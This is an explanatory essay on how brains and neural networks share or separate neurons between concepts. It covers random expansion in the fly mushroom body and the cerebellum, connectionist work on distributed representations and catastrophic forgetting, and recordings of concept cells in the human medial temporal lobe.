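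Related inputs still share more neurons than unrelated ones. When 5% of neurons are active, two unrelated patterns have 5% of their active neurons in common. Patterns with a correlation of 0.5 share 24%, and those with a correlation of 0.9 share 64%. So even in a randomly wired network, a shared neuron is some evidence that two inputs are related.

This explains how the fruit fly's smell circuit can have two seemingly opposite descriptions. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) compares it to locality-sensitive hashing, a computing technique that gives similar items similar codes so that a program can find near matches quickly. Others describe it as separating similar smells. A random expansion with a threshold does both, because it reduces the similarities between inputs but keeps their order.

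### Theories of the cerebellum

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain important for coordinating movement, works this way. Its main inputs are mossy fibres, which connect to a huge number of tiny granule cells. Each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibres. In both theories, these connections are random. The granule cells send signals to Purkinje cells, each of which adds up tens of thousands of inputs and learns which patterns call for which response.

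A small example shows why this separates patterns. Suppose a granule cell becomes active only if all four of its mossy fibres are active, and two patterns share 80% of their active fibres. A granule cell that is active for the first pattern is also active for the second only if all four of its fibres are among the shared ones, which has a probability of about 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. If the patterns share half their active fibres, the probability is about 6%.

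The expansion also lets a linear readout separate inputs that it couldn't separate before. A weighted sum of two neurons A and B cannot pick out the inputs in which exactly one of them is active, because if the sum is positive for A alone and for B alone, it is even larger for both. Add a third neuron C that is active only when A and B are both active, and the sum A + B − 2C is positive only when exactly one of A and B is active. With enough random combinations of inputs, some will probably help with whatever distinction the animal later has to learn. Neuroscientists have since made a similar argument about prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, a property they call mixed selectivity.

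*Additive function approximation in the brain* proves that the number of inputs to each random neuron sets how many inputs the network can combine at once. If each cell has four inputs, a reader can learn a sum of many functions that each depend on up to four fibres, but not a function that depends on the joint state of ten. The paper finds similar sparse random wiring in the cerebellum, the insect mushroom body and the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in memory. It also cites earlier work suggesting that the number of connections in these areas balances the variety of responses against the resources that wiring requires.

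### Kanerva's memory and Rahimi and Recht's kernels

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, described in his 1988 book, used random expansion to store data. In his main example, an address is a string of 1,000 bits, and the memory has a million storage locations with fixed random addresses. To store something, the memory finds every location whose address differs from the given one in at most 451 bits, and adds the data to all of them. Two random addresses differ in about 500 bits on average, so only about one location in a thousand is close enough, or about 1,000 of the million. To read, the memory finds the nearby locations in the same way and adds up their contents.

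Two unrelated addresses share about one of these locations. By the threshold calculation, two addresses that differ in only 100 bits share about a quarter of their locations. Kanerva wanted this overlap between similar addresses because without it, a person or program could not retrieve the right data from a slightly wrong or incomplete address.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features to modern machine learning in 2007 for another purpose. Kernel methods make predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to every training example, with a formula called a kernel. This is slow when there are millions of examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced the formula with a layer of random features and trained only the connections that read from it. For the most common kernel, each feature is a cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs, and the overlap of two sets of responses approximates

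$$z(x) \cdot z(y) \approx e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/2}$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of responses to $x$ and $\lVert x-y \rVert$ is the distance between the two inputs. Inputs at a distance of 0.5 have an overlap of 0.88, while those at a distance of 3 have an overlap of only 0.01. The method succeeds to the extent that it reproduces these similarities, so the overlap of nearby inputs is what makes it work.

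Both designs still required a choice about how overlap should depend on similarity. Kanerva made it by setting the 451-bit limit, and Rahimi and Recht by choosing the cosine and the spread of the random weights. Randomness only removes the need to decide this separately for every pair of inputs. It also doesn't help when two inputs look alike but need different responses, like the mushroom picker's edible species and its poisonous double, or when they look different but need the same response.

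### Random expansion amplifies noise

Random connections separate similar inputs even when those inputs are noisy versions of the same thing. Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2014 that random expansion amplifies this noise, and that the amplification is stronger for sparser codes.

The table of correlations indicates the size of the effect. Suppose two sightings of one cat have an input correlation of 0.9, while a cat and a dog have a correlation of 0.5. If we measure the difference between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation, the cat and the dog differ five times as much as the two sightings. After an expansion with 5% of neurons active, the difference is 0.8 for the cat and the dog and 0.38 for the two sightings, a ratio of about 2. With 1% active, the ratio is slightly lower.

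Expansion may still be worthwhile, because a reader can average over many neurons and gains the new distinctions that expansion makes possible. But more separation is not always better. Babadi and Sompolinsky also found that connections that reflect how the inputs cluster do better than random ones, reducing both the variation among versions of the same input and the overlap between different inputs. This undermines the most attractive part of the hypothesis, that random connections need no learning, because the better connections require the network to have learned which inputs belong together.

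### Random wiring in the fly mushroom body

The fruit fly is a good subject for testing whether brains are wired at random, because its mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, has the layout that Marr described and is small enough to map in detail. The fly sorts signals from its smell receptors into 51 channels, and about 150 projection neurons carry them to the mushroom body. About 2,200 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain receive them. A Kenyon cell has several claw-like endings, each of which grips one terminal of a projection neuron. It sends a signal only when several of its inputs are active at once, and inhibition keeps most Kenyon cells quiet.

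In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs to one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies. They identified the source of the input to about half of each cell's claws and found no pattern in how inputs were combined on a cell, though some channels had more connections than others. According to the review *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila*, the combinations were not predicted by the smells the inputs responded to, their anatomy, or their developmental origin.

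Other experiments fit a random code. If a smell has no fixed representation in the mushroom body, flies must be able to learn from whatever pattern they happen to have. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, reported that flies can learn to associate arbitrary input patterns with an outcome. Although a smell activates different Kenyon cells in different flies, the neurons that read from Kenyon cells respond in similar ways from one fly to another. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, attributed this similarity to the number of Kenyon cells that converge on each output neuron, and found that it does not require learning. Rahimi and Recht's method works for a similar reason, since its individual features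 are arbitrary but a sum over many of them is predictable.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) reexamined these connections in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, with far more data from a single brain. Using electron microscope images of a whole female fly brain, they traced 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells, about 62% of the claws on the right side. They then compared the real connections with 10,000 simulated networks in which each claw connected to a randomly chosen terminal.

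In the real network, a group of channels, nearly all of which respond mainly to food smells, connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. They connected to 1,916 claws, whereas the simulated networks averaged 1,422 with a standard deviation of 36. A partial map of another fly's brain contained a similar group. When Zheng and colleagues reduced their data to the size of Caron's sample, the pattern disappeared, so the earlier study was probably too small to detect it.

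Much of the structure seems to come from the neurons' positions. The food channels send their branches to the same parts of the mushroom body, so a Kenyon cell with branches there is likely to connect to several of them. Another simulation connected each claw at random to one of its five nearest terminals. The food group then received 1,891 claws on average, close to the real number, and no longer stood out as unusually interconnected. Individual connections may therefore be random, but development has placed certain inputs side by side, so related smells share neurons.

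The food smells matter to the fly for the same reason, and a single piece of fruit may well give off several of them at once. The wiring doesn't show which of these relations matters. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships in natural sources*, a study of the fly's neural responses, points towards the second. By its reasoning, a random network should largely preserve the similarities among smells at the receptors, as the threshold calculation also predicts. The study instead found that the mushroom body's responses have a structure that is consistent from fly to fly, and it links this structure to how odours occur in natural sources.

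The structure also doesn't help the fly discriminate smells in general, at least in simulations. Zheng and colleagues tested several networks on telling simulated smells apart. A network in which all channels were equally likely to connect to any claw made the fewest errors. The real network's performance recovered only when all the activity came through the food group and a second, less tightly connected group. Zheng and colleagues speculate that the fly trades some discrimination for an ability to generalise, or that it samples combinations of food smells more densely because they are common, much as the centre of the human retina samples an image more finely than the edges. Their model was simple, with no feedback among neurons, and they stress that the effect on real learning is unknown.

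Random sampling may still be a good description of other parts of the circuit. Zheng and colleagues found little or no structure in the inputs to one of the three main types of Kenyon cell. Some Kenyon cells also receive visual signals, and the connectome study *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* found that they sample their inputs at random. But only 469 of the 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals to the central brain reach the main group of visual Kenyon cells, directly or indirectly, and this set appears to be fairly fixed.

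### Shared inputs in the mouse cerebellum

The cerebellum is also less random than Marr and Albus supposed. A granule cell cannot connect to just any mossy fibre, because its short branches reach only nearby ones. Gilmer and Person (2017), in *Morphological Constraints on Cerebellar Granule Cell Combinatorial Diversity*, built a spatially realistic model to study how this layout affects the combinations of inputs available to granule cells.

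In *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (2022), Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues tested the wiring directly. They cut a piece of a mouse's cerebellum into 1,176 slices about 45 nanometres thick, imaged them with an electron microscope and used artificial networks to trace the neurons. In the 2021 preprint, they reported on 4,400 granule cells and 1,145 mossy fibre terminals. There were about three granule cells for each terminal, and each granule cell had 4.4 branches on average.

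They compared the result with simulated networks whose connections were random within anatomical limits. Pairs of real granule cells shared two or more terminals more often than simulated pairs did. The most connected third of the terminals also reached four times as many granule cells as the least connected third. Both patterns make the granule cells' activity more redundant than in Marr and Albus's scheme.

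In simulations, the effect of this wiring on how well the network separated patterns depended on the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues measured the dimensionality of the granule cells' activity, roughly the number of independent ways in which it can vary. The real wiring produced a lower dimensionality than random wiring when the inputs were very different from one another, and a higher one when they were similar. They argue that granule cells with the same inputs amplify small changes in those inputs but lose some of the total range. In the published abstract, they describe the benefit as resilience to noise and the loss of capacity as negligible.

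This gives some support to Babadi and Sompolinsky's warning about noise, since a circuit built only to maximise separation would not repeat its inputs. It is weaker evidence about related concepts, because a wiring diagram of the cerebellum does not show what each mossy fibre signals, whereas the food channels in the fly have known meanings. The fibres that meet on the same granule cells could carry related information, or the same few reliable signals could reach many cells. The simulations also simplified each granule cell to be either on or off.

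In both animals, then, individual connections may form by chance, while something else influences how likely each one is. Artificial networks are partly similar. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) measured the covariances of the weights in each layer of trained image classifiers, which describe how the weights tend to vary together. New networks with random weights drawn to match these learned covariances performed about as well as the trained ones.

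### Random tuning curves

Random codes can come from fixed wiring. They may also come from neurons that respond irregularly to a continuous quantity, such as the position of an arm. A neuron's tuning curve is its average response at each value of that quantity. Textbook tuning curves have a single smooth peak, but real ones often have several bumps of different sizes.

Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2025), in *Random compressed coding with neurons*, asked how well a population of neurons could work if its tuning curves were random. They found a trade-off between local precision and the risk of large errors. If the curves are very irregular, even a tiny movement of the arm changes the responses of many neurons, so the code can distinguish nearby positions precisely. But irregular curves also produce many different patterns over the full range of positions, and two distant positions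 may happen to have similar ones. A little noise can then make a decoder confuse the two, producing an error as large as the distance between them.

A rough calculation shows why the code can nevertheless be very accurate. Suppose the curves vary quickly enough to give 100 effectively unrelated patterns over the range of positions, and noise makes the reader confuse the true pattern with any given wrong one with probability $e^{-0.1N}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons (the 0.1 is invented and would depend on the noise). With 100 neurons, the chance of a large error is about 100 × $e^{-10}$, or 0.45%. Curves that vary 100 times as quickly would give 10,000 patterns and a hundredfold gain in local precision, but they would raise the chance of a large error to about 45%. Adding 46 neurons would bring it back to 0.45%.

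Blanco Malerba and colleagues found that the best curves have an intermediate smoothness, at which local and large errors balance. The accuracy of the code then improves exponentially with the number of neurons. Their analysis of recordings from monkey motor cortex suggested that it uses this kind of code. The senior author, Rava Azeredo da Silveira, works at IOB, an eye research institute in Basel. He said in its announcement, *Brain's efficiency emerges from randomness* (2025), that "the right amount of randomness" can make neural codes extremely efficient.

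Smoother curves give neighbouring positions overlapping patterns, so most mistakes caused by noise are small. If every position had an independent random pattern, the patterns would be nearly orthogonal, but noise would be as likely to turn one position into a distant one as into its neighbour. Mistaking an arm position for one a millimetre away rarely matters, but mistaking it for one on the other side of the body might.

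## The case for letting related concepts overlap, 1981 to 1995

Overlapping patterns can help with learning as well as limit the damage from noise. The connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, argued this in the 1980s. Part of what a network learns about one concept also applies to related concepts, without further training, if their patterns of activity overlap, but none of it does if the patterns are orthogonal.

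Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, agreed that orthogonal patterns would prevent interference between memories. They objected that such patterns would also prevent generalisation, one of the most interesting properties of distributed codes. In their account, interference and generalisation are the same effect, called interference when a network has to remember unrelated facts and generalisation when the facts are similar enough for one to be a good guide to another.

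### What a sparrow inherits from a robin

Suppose a linear readout has to learn which birds lay eggs. Its weights $v$ start at zero, and its answer for a bird with direction $w$ is $v \cdot w$, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. When it receives the correct answer $t$ for bird $i$, it changes its weights by a simple rule:

$$v \leftarrow v + (t - v \cdot w_i)\, w_i$$

After one update on "robins lay eggs", the weights equal the direction for "robin". The answer for robins is now 1, and the answer for sparrows is the overlap of the two directions. If the overlap is 0.6, the answer for sparrows is 0.6, even though the readout was never trained on sparrows. If the directions are orthogonal, the answer is 0, and if they are random, it is close to 0.

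If the property is instead a red breast, which robins have and sparrows lack, the same update still gives sparrows 0.6, which is now an error. A second update, on "sparrows have no red breast", removes that error but lowers the answer for robins to 0.64. Training on robins again corrects their answer but brings back part of the error for sparrows. If training keeps alternating, the error for robins after each round shrinks from 0.36 to 0.13 and then to 0.05, and the weights approach the corrected readout described earlier, which separates the two birds exactly. The readout can therefore learn the distinction despite the overlap, but only if training continues to include robins.

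### Apes and onions

Hinton and colleagues described how a network could learn how widely to generalize a fact. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If you then learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, you will start to suspect that the taste is unique to chimpanzees.

For a network to follow this reasoning, each ape's pattern needs one part that is the same for all apes and another that is its own. The fact about chimpanzees first becomes attached to both parts. Facts about other apes then strengthen or weaken its connection to the shared part. Suppose the shared part gives any two apes an overlap of 0.5. The update rule for the birds then gives these answers to whether gorillas like onions:

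| After an update on | Other apes dislike onions | Other apes like onions |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gibbons | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Orangutans | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Hinton had already run a very simple version of this scheme in a computer simulation in 1981.

Networks without shared units can also produce this kind of transfer. McClelland and Rogers, in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, describe an older proposal by Ross Quillian in which memory stores a fact about all animals once, under "animal", and finds it by searching upwards from the particular species. Such a memory also generalises immediately to new species. Hinton and colleagues conceded that a network with one unit for each concept behaves much like a distributed one if each unit partly activates the units for similar concepts. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual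 Knowledge*, rejected both single-neuron and fully distributed codes, and favoured a compact code derived from the single-neuron kind.

Shared units allow categories to cut across one another. The representation of a chimpanzee can share one set of units with those of other apes and a different set with those of other pets, so facts about either group carry over to chimpanzees.

### Coarse coding

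Overlap between similar things can also make a code more precise. Hinton and colleagues asked how accurately a set of on-off units can record the position of a dot in a square. If each of 10,000 units covers its own cell in a 100 by 100 grid, the units can distinguish 100 positions as the dot moves straight across the square.

In coarse coding, each unit instead covers a large circular zone that overlaps with many others. The pattern of activity changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any zone. If the square has sides of length 1 and the $n$ zones have radius $r$ and random centres, a line across the square passes through about $2rn$ zones and crosses two edges for each. With 10,000 units and a radius of 0.1, this gives about 4,000 changes, 40 times the accuracy of the grid. In a space of $k$ dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to

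$$n\, r^{k-1}$$

so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate.

Neighbouring positions share nearly all their active units, while distant ones share none. This overlap causes problems when several dots fall within the same zone, so Hinton and colleagues suggested as a rough rule that zones should be about as wide as the spacing between simultaneous dots. A linear readout will also respond similarly to neighbouring positions. The code therefore suits tasks such as reaching for a cup, where the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses around it. It does not suit deciding which side of a border a house stands on, because the answer changes abruptly at the border.

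### Unrelated words on shared units

Hinton and colleagues showed that even unrelated items can share units, using the example of linking short written words to their meanings. One would expect a separate unit for each word to work best here, because a short word's spelling gives almost no information about its meaning. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer becomes active for a set of words, such as all those with a certain beginning, and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature becomes active only if all the active middle units support it.

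A wrong feature gets through only if every active unit's set happens to contain some other word with that feature. If a proportion $p$ of words have the feature, each set contains $w$ words and each word activates $u$ middle units, the probability of this is

$$\left[1 - (1-p)^{w-1}\right]^u$$

If a word activates five units, each shared by a set of 11 words, the probability that all five sets include another word with a particular feature of meaning is about 8 in a million when 1% of words have that feature, but 57% when 20% do. So unrelated words can safely share units if each feature of meaning belongs to few words.

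A network can do better by adjusting its connections in response to errors. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 middle units to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. Each meaning had about a fifth of the available features. After training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. They then tested it with each middle unit removed in turn. It made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

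They also added noise to the connections and retrained the network on most of the words. Performance on the words they left out improved too, although the words' meanings were random and therefore unrelated. The noise had damaged weights that all the words used, so repairing the weights for some words helped the rest. Sharing weights between unrelated items thus helped restore what the network had already learned, but it could not have helped the network infer the meaning of a new word, because the meanings were random.

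### The family-tree network

In the ape example, the theorist chooses which patterns overlap. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) wanted a network to learn this itself. He considered random patterns a sensible default for someone with no better idea, but pointed out that they lose the ability to generalise. For example, suppose a network has learned that husbands and wives are of similar age, using a unit that is active for old people. If it then learns that Jane is old, and her pattern includes that unit, it can infer that her husband is probably old too, which a random pattern would not allow.

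Hinton's network learned about two families, one English and one Italian. The two family trees had the same shape, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to activate the right answers, in this case Margaret and Jennifer. There were 104 such questions.

Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the inputs were orthogonal and contained no information about which people were similar. The input units for people fed into a group of only six units, and those for relationships fed into another six. Both groups fed into a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributes to the error and adjusts the connection to reduce it.

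After 1,500 passes through 100 of the questions, the network answered all of them correctly. Hinton then tested it on the other four. He ran the experiment twice, from different random starting weights, and the network answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other.

Some of the six units for people had recognisable meanings. One mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded a person's sex. Hinton thought this was probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer, so the network didn't need to encode the sex of the person in the question.

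Most units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position in the other family tree. Colin and his Italian counterpart, Alfonso, never appear in the same fact, but they share units because they have the same role. This lets the network apply what it learns about one family to the other. The overlap also caused the network to slightly activate the corresponding member of the wrong family in all four test questions.

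Four test questions are too few to measure how well the network generalised. With six units for 24 people, some people had to share units, so the experiment is better evidence about which people share units than about whether they would do so in a larger layer.

### The superposition catastrophe

The family-tree network handled one question at a time. When several items are active at once in the same units, their patterns can blend into one that fits other items equally well. Christoph von der Malsburg, a neuroscientist and physicist, named this the superposition catastrophe. The two dots whose coordinates become mixed up, described earlier, are an example. (Superposition in the sense of storing features in overlapping directions is a separate idea, though it can lead to the same problem.)

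Activating two patterns at once can be ambiguous even with only four on-off units. Let "cat" be 1100, "dog" 0011, "hen" 1010 and "fox" 0101. Each pattern is clear by itself, but a cat and a dog together activate all four units, as do a hen and a fox, so no readout can tell the two pairs apart.

A large, sparse code avoids most such accidents if its patterns are random. If each item activates 20 of 1,000 units, two items together activate about 40. The chance that these include all 20 units of some other random item is less than 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. But if the code reflects relatedness, "mule" might share half its active units with "horse" and the other half with "donkey". A horse and a donkey standing together would then activate the whole pattern for a mule. This mistake would not be rare, because horses and donkeys tend to appear in the same places.

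Hinton and colleagues suggested two remedies. A network can have separate groups of units for separate roles, so that "chimpanzee" as the one who likes doesn't mix with "onion" as the thing liked. It can also use units that respond to combinations, as the zones in coarse coding do. Each zone responds to a horizontal and a vertical position together, so two dots stay distinct if they are far enough apart.

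Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2014 that the same problem may explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective. They trained a network to hold several words in memory at once, using the same units for all of them. The network developed units that responded to single letters or words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words.

### Catastrophic interference

Overlap can also destroy older knowledge when a network learns things one after another. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with simple arithmetic, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 and a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the 17 corresponding sums with 2. Within five rounds, it got only 20% of the old sums right. After ten it got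 1% right, and by the fifteenth it got none right.

People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with the old ones but did not erase them suddenly. When McCloskey and Cohen tested a network on a similar task, its memory of the old pairs collapsed suddenly, as had happened with the sums.

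The readout for red breasts shows how this can happen. Suppose it learns about robins and then, one at a time, about birds without red breasts, and every pair of birds has an overlap of 0.6. The answer for robins falls from 1 to 0.64, then 0.50, then 0.44, and approaches 0.4. Each correction makes the answer right for the new bird without preserving the answer for robins. Networks with several layers can lose more, because new training also changes the patterns that represent the old items.

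The loss is sometimes less complete than it looks. A network that gets all the old items wrong may relearn them much faster than it first learned them, which means that some of the knowledge was still in the weights. Later work found exceptions.

Rats may forget in a similar way. French's 1999 review describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. French thought it reasonable to conclude that learning the second delay had erased what the rats had learned about the first, but he left open how common such forgetting is in animals.

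### French's proposal to reduce overlap

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed the forgetting on overlap. He called it "crosstalk with a vengeance", because one new item could disrupt everything a network had learned even when it had plenty of capacity left. He measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of their activities at each unit and averaging over the units.

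His remedy was to concentrate each pattern in fewer units. At every training step, his method slightly raises the activity of the most active units in the middle layer, lowers that of the others and adjusts the incoming connections to match. Learning a new item then mostly changes the connections of a few units, which older items may not use much.

French trained a network with eight middle units on 11 associations, taught it one more, and then measured how long it took to relearn one of the originals. An ordinary network needed 330 passes on average. Concentrating activity in one unit reduced this to 81, and concentrating it in two reduced it to 53. Using four or more units gave no improvement. He stopped every run at 500 passes, so the slower averages may be too low.

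He expected less overlap to worsen generalisation, and called the trade-off inevitable, but did not measure generalisation in this experiment. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a less drastic method he developed later. A second network learns a prototype for each desired output. The main network then makes its pattern for a new item resemble that item's prototype, and moves it away from the previous item's pattern by an amount that depends on how much the two items' desired outputs differ. Patterns for items that need similar responses can therefore still overlap. This method also greatly reduced forgetting, without concentrating each pattern in a few units.

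### Two learning systems

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the trade-off by using two systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores each episode quickly, in a sparse pattern that overlaps little even with the patterns for similar episodes. The cortex learns slowly and gives related things overlapping patterns, so that it can generalise. The hippocampus later reactivates the episodes, perhaps during sleep, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time while also learning from other experiences. This fits the observation that people with hippocampal damage often lose recent memories but keep older ones. Later recordings have tested whether hippocampal patterns overlap as little as the theory proposes.

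The theory needs cortical learning to be interleaved and slow. Interleaving works because each return to an old item repairs the damage from the new one, as in alternating between robins and sparrows. Slow learning stops any one experience from having too much influence. Suppose the units that all birds share are connected to "can fly" with a strength of 1, and the network is then trained on a penguin. If it corrects half the error at once, the strength falls to 0.5, and the network no longer clearly predicts that robins can fly. If it corrects 1% of the error, the strength falls only to 0.99. Over many examples, the shared connection comes to reflect birds in general, and the units specific to penguins can learn the exception.

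McClelland and his colleagues tested this in a network already trained on facts about several plants and animals. Training it only on new facts about penguins taught it those facts quickly but badly damaged what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the new facts with the old ones, the network learned more slowly, with little damage to its earlier learning.

Later experiments with rats showed that the cortex does not always learn slowly. In 2007, Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues reported that rats that had spent weeks learning where in an arena to find food of various flavours could then learn two new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial. The rats still remembered the new pairs if the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, which suggests that the cortex had already learned them.

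McClelland revised the theory in 2013 after new simulations. His network learned a new item quickly and with little interference if the item was consistent with what it had already learned, while an exception like the penguin still needed slow, interleaved training. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington had similarly found that later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference in networks first trained on random samples from a highly structured set of items. Interference is low because consistent items need only small corrections. In the ape example, a network that has learned that three kinds of ape like onions already outputs 0.88 for gorillas. Learning that gorillas like them too requires a correction of only 0.12, which hardly disturbs what the network has learned about the others.

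## What recordings from brains show, 2005 to 2026

The theory of complementary learning systems predicts that activity patterns in the hippocampus overlap little, even for similar episodes, while related things share neurons in the cortex. Testing this in people requires electrodes inside the brain, which researchers can use only in patients who need them for medical reasons. Some patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs spend seven to ten days in hospital with fine wires in the medial temporal lobe, so that surgeons can find where their seizures begin. This region includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex next to them, and people with severe damage to it can hardly form new memories. The wires also pick up pulses from single neurons, so researchers can see which ones respond while a patient looks at pictures on a laptop.

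### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known recordings of this kind come from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). Eight patients each looked at between 71 and 114 images of famous people, places and other things. When a neuron responded to an image, the team soon showed the patient different pictures of the same person or thing. They recorded 343 single units, whose pulses seemed to come from one neuron, and 650 multi-units, which mix the pulses of several neurons that the analysis could not separate. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture.

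One neuron fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks, according to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. Some neurons also fired in response to a person's written and spoken name, which shares no visual features with a photograph. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

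These cells revived an old argument over whether the brain has a neuron for each concept. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, traces the idea through William James's "pontifical" cells, Jerzy Konorski's "gnostic" cells, Jerome Lettvin's "grandmother" cells and Barlow's "cardinal" cells. *A theory of the brain* and its sequel, *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argue that the brain uses such cells widely. Quian Quiroga and several co-workers from the 2005 study argued against this view in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

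Showing someone 100 pictures is not enough to tell whether a neuron responds to only one concept. Suppose that a person recognises 10,000 people, places and things, and that each neuron responds to 50 of them, or 0.5%. If researchers show 100 of the 10,000 at random, a given neuron has a 61% chance (0.995<sup>100</sup>) of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 9% chance of responding to two or more. So 77% of the neurons that respond to anything would respond to only one of the things shown, and would seem to represent a single concept.

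Stephen Waydo and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2006 to estimate the true fraction from the recordings. They arrived at about 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to somewhere between 50 and 160 of them. The number of responses points the same way. If each neuron served one concept in 10,000, then 100 random pictures should have excited only about 10 of the 993 units. (This comparison is rough, because the team chose pictures that suited the patients' interests and a multi-unit contains several neurons.)

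However, such recordings fit a model with two populations of neurons much better than one in which every neuron responds to the same fraction of pictures, which fits badly. In the two-population model of the hippocampus, about 7% of neurons respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% respond to about 0.1%. With 100 pictures, more than 90% of the neurons that respond to two or more would belong to the 7%. Findings about neurons with several known concepts therefore mostly describe this small, unusually responsive group.

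### Do the concepts on one neuron belong together?

The Aniston neuron later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Another cell responded to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa but to no other landmark. A third responded to a spider and a snake, and a fourth to Oprah Winfrey and, more weakly, Whoopi Goldberg. These examples suggest that related concepts share neurons, but they may not be representative, because people remember the pairs that make sense.

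De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested the idea systematically in 99 sessions with 49 patients. In each session, a patient saw about 100 pictures of familiar people and places, six times each. In 24 of the sessions, the patients also rated how related 10 to 15 of the pictures were to one another, from 0 to 10. In those 24 sessions, 32 units responded to more than one picture.

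One neuron in the hippocampus responded to pictures of three of the patient's relatives and two celebrities whom the patient linked to one of those relatives. It did not respond to another member of the family. The average association between the pictures it responded to was 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.12 between those pictures and the rest. The same difference held across the 19 single units. Across the 13 multi-units, the difference was in the same direction but not significant, perhaps because two pictures can excite different neurons in the same multi-unit.

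Patients could not rate thousands of pairs, so De Falco and colleagues also used a search engine to score associations, comparing the number of web pages that mention both names with the numbers that mention each. The scores agreed better than chance with the personal ratings of 11 of the 12 patients who gave ratings. Using these scores, they included 261 units that responded to more than one picture, and again found that pictures that shared a unit were more associated than other pairs.

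The data did not support several simpler explanations for the shared responses. The pairs that shared a neuron were no more famous than other pairs, so the result was not just an effect of famous faces exciting more neurons. When a neuron responded to two actors, those two were more closely associated than other pairs of actors, so broad categories did not explain the result either. The patients also did not seem to be thinking of one person on seeing the other. The responses began after about 253 milliseconds on average, compared with about 409 milliseconds in an earlier experiment in which people called an image to mind from a cue.

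Relatedness still made only a modest difference to any one neuron. A neuron that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of responding to a second if the two were highly associated, and about a 1% chance if they were not. If each neuron is either on or off, and two patterns have the same number of neurons on, the share of active neurons they have in common equals the overlap as defined earlier. So even Aniston and Kudrow would have an overlap of only about 0.04, which is more than chance would give but still nearly orthogonal.

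The two probabilities also limit the claim by De Falco and colleagues that concepts on one neuron are "typically related". Suppose that a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, and that five of the other 99 are highly associated with it and 94 are not. The neuron will also respond to an average of 0.2 associated pictures and 0.94 others. Most of its extra concepts would then be unrelated to the first, because there are so many more unrelated concepts. The true share of related concepts is probably higher, since a web search cannot detect personal associations, such as a patient having met her husband in Sydney. But the data are stronger evidence of a bias towards related concepts than of related concepts being the majority.

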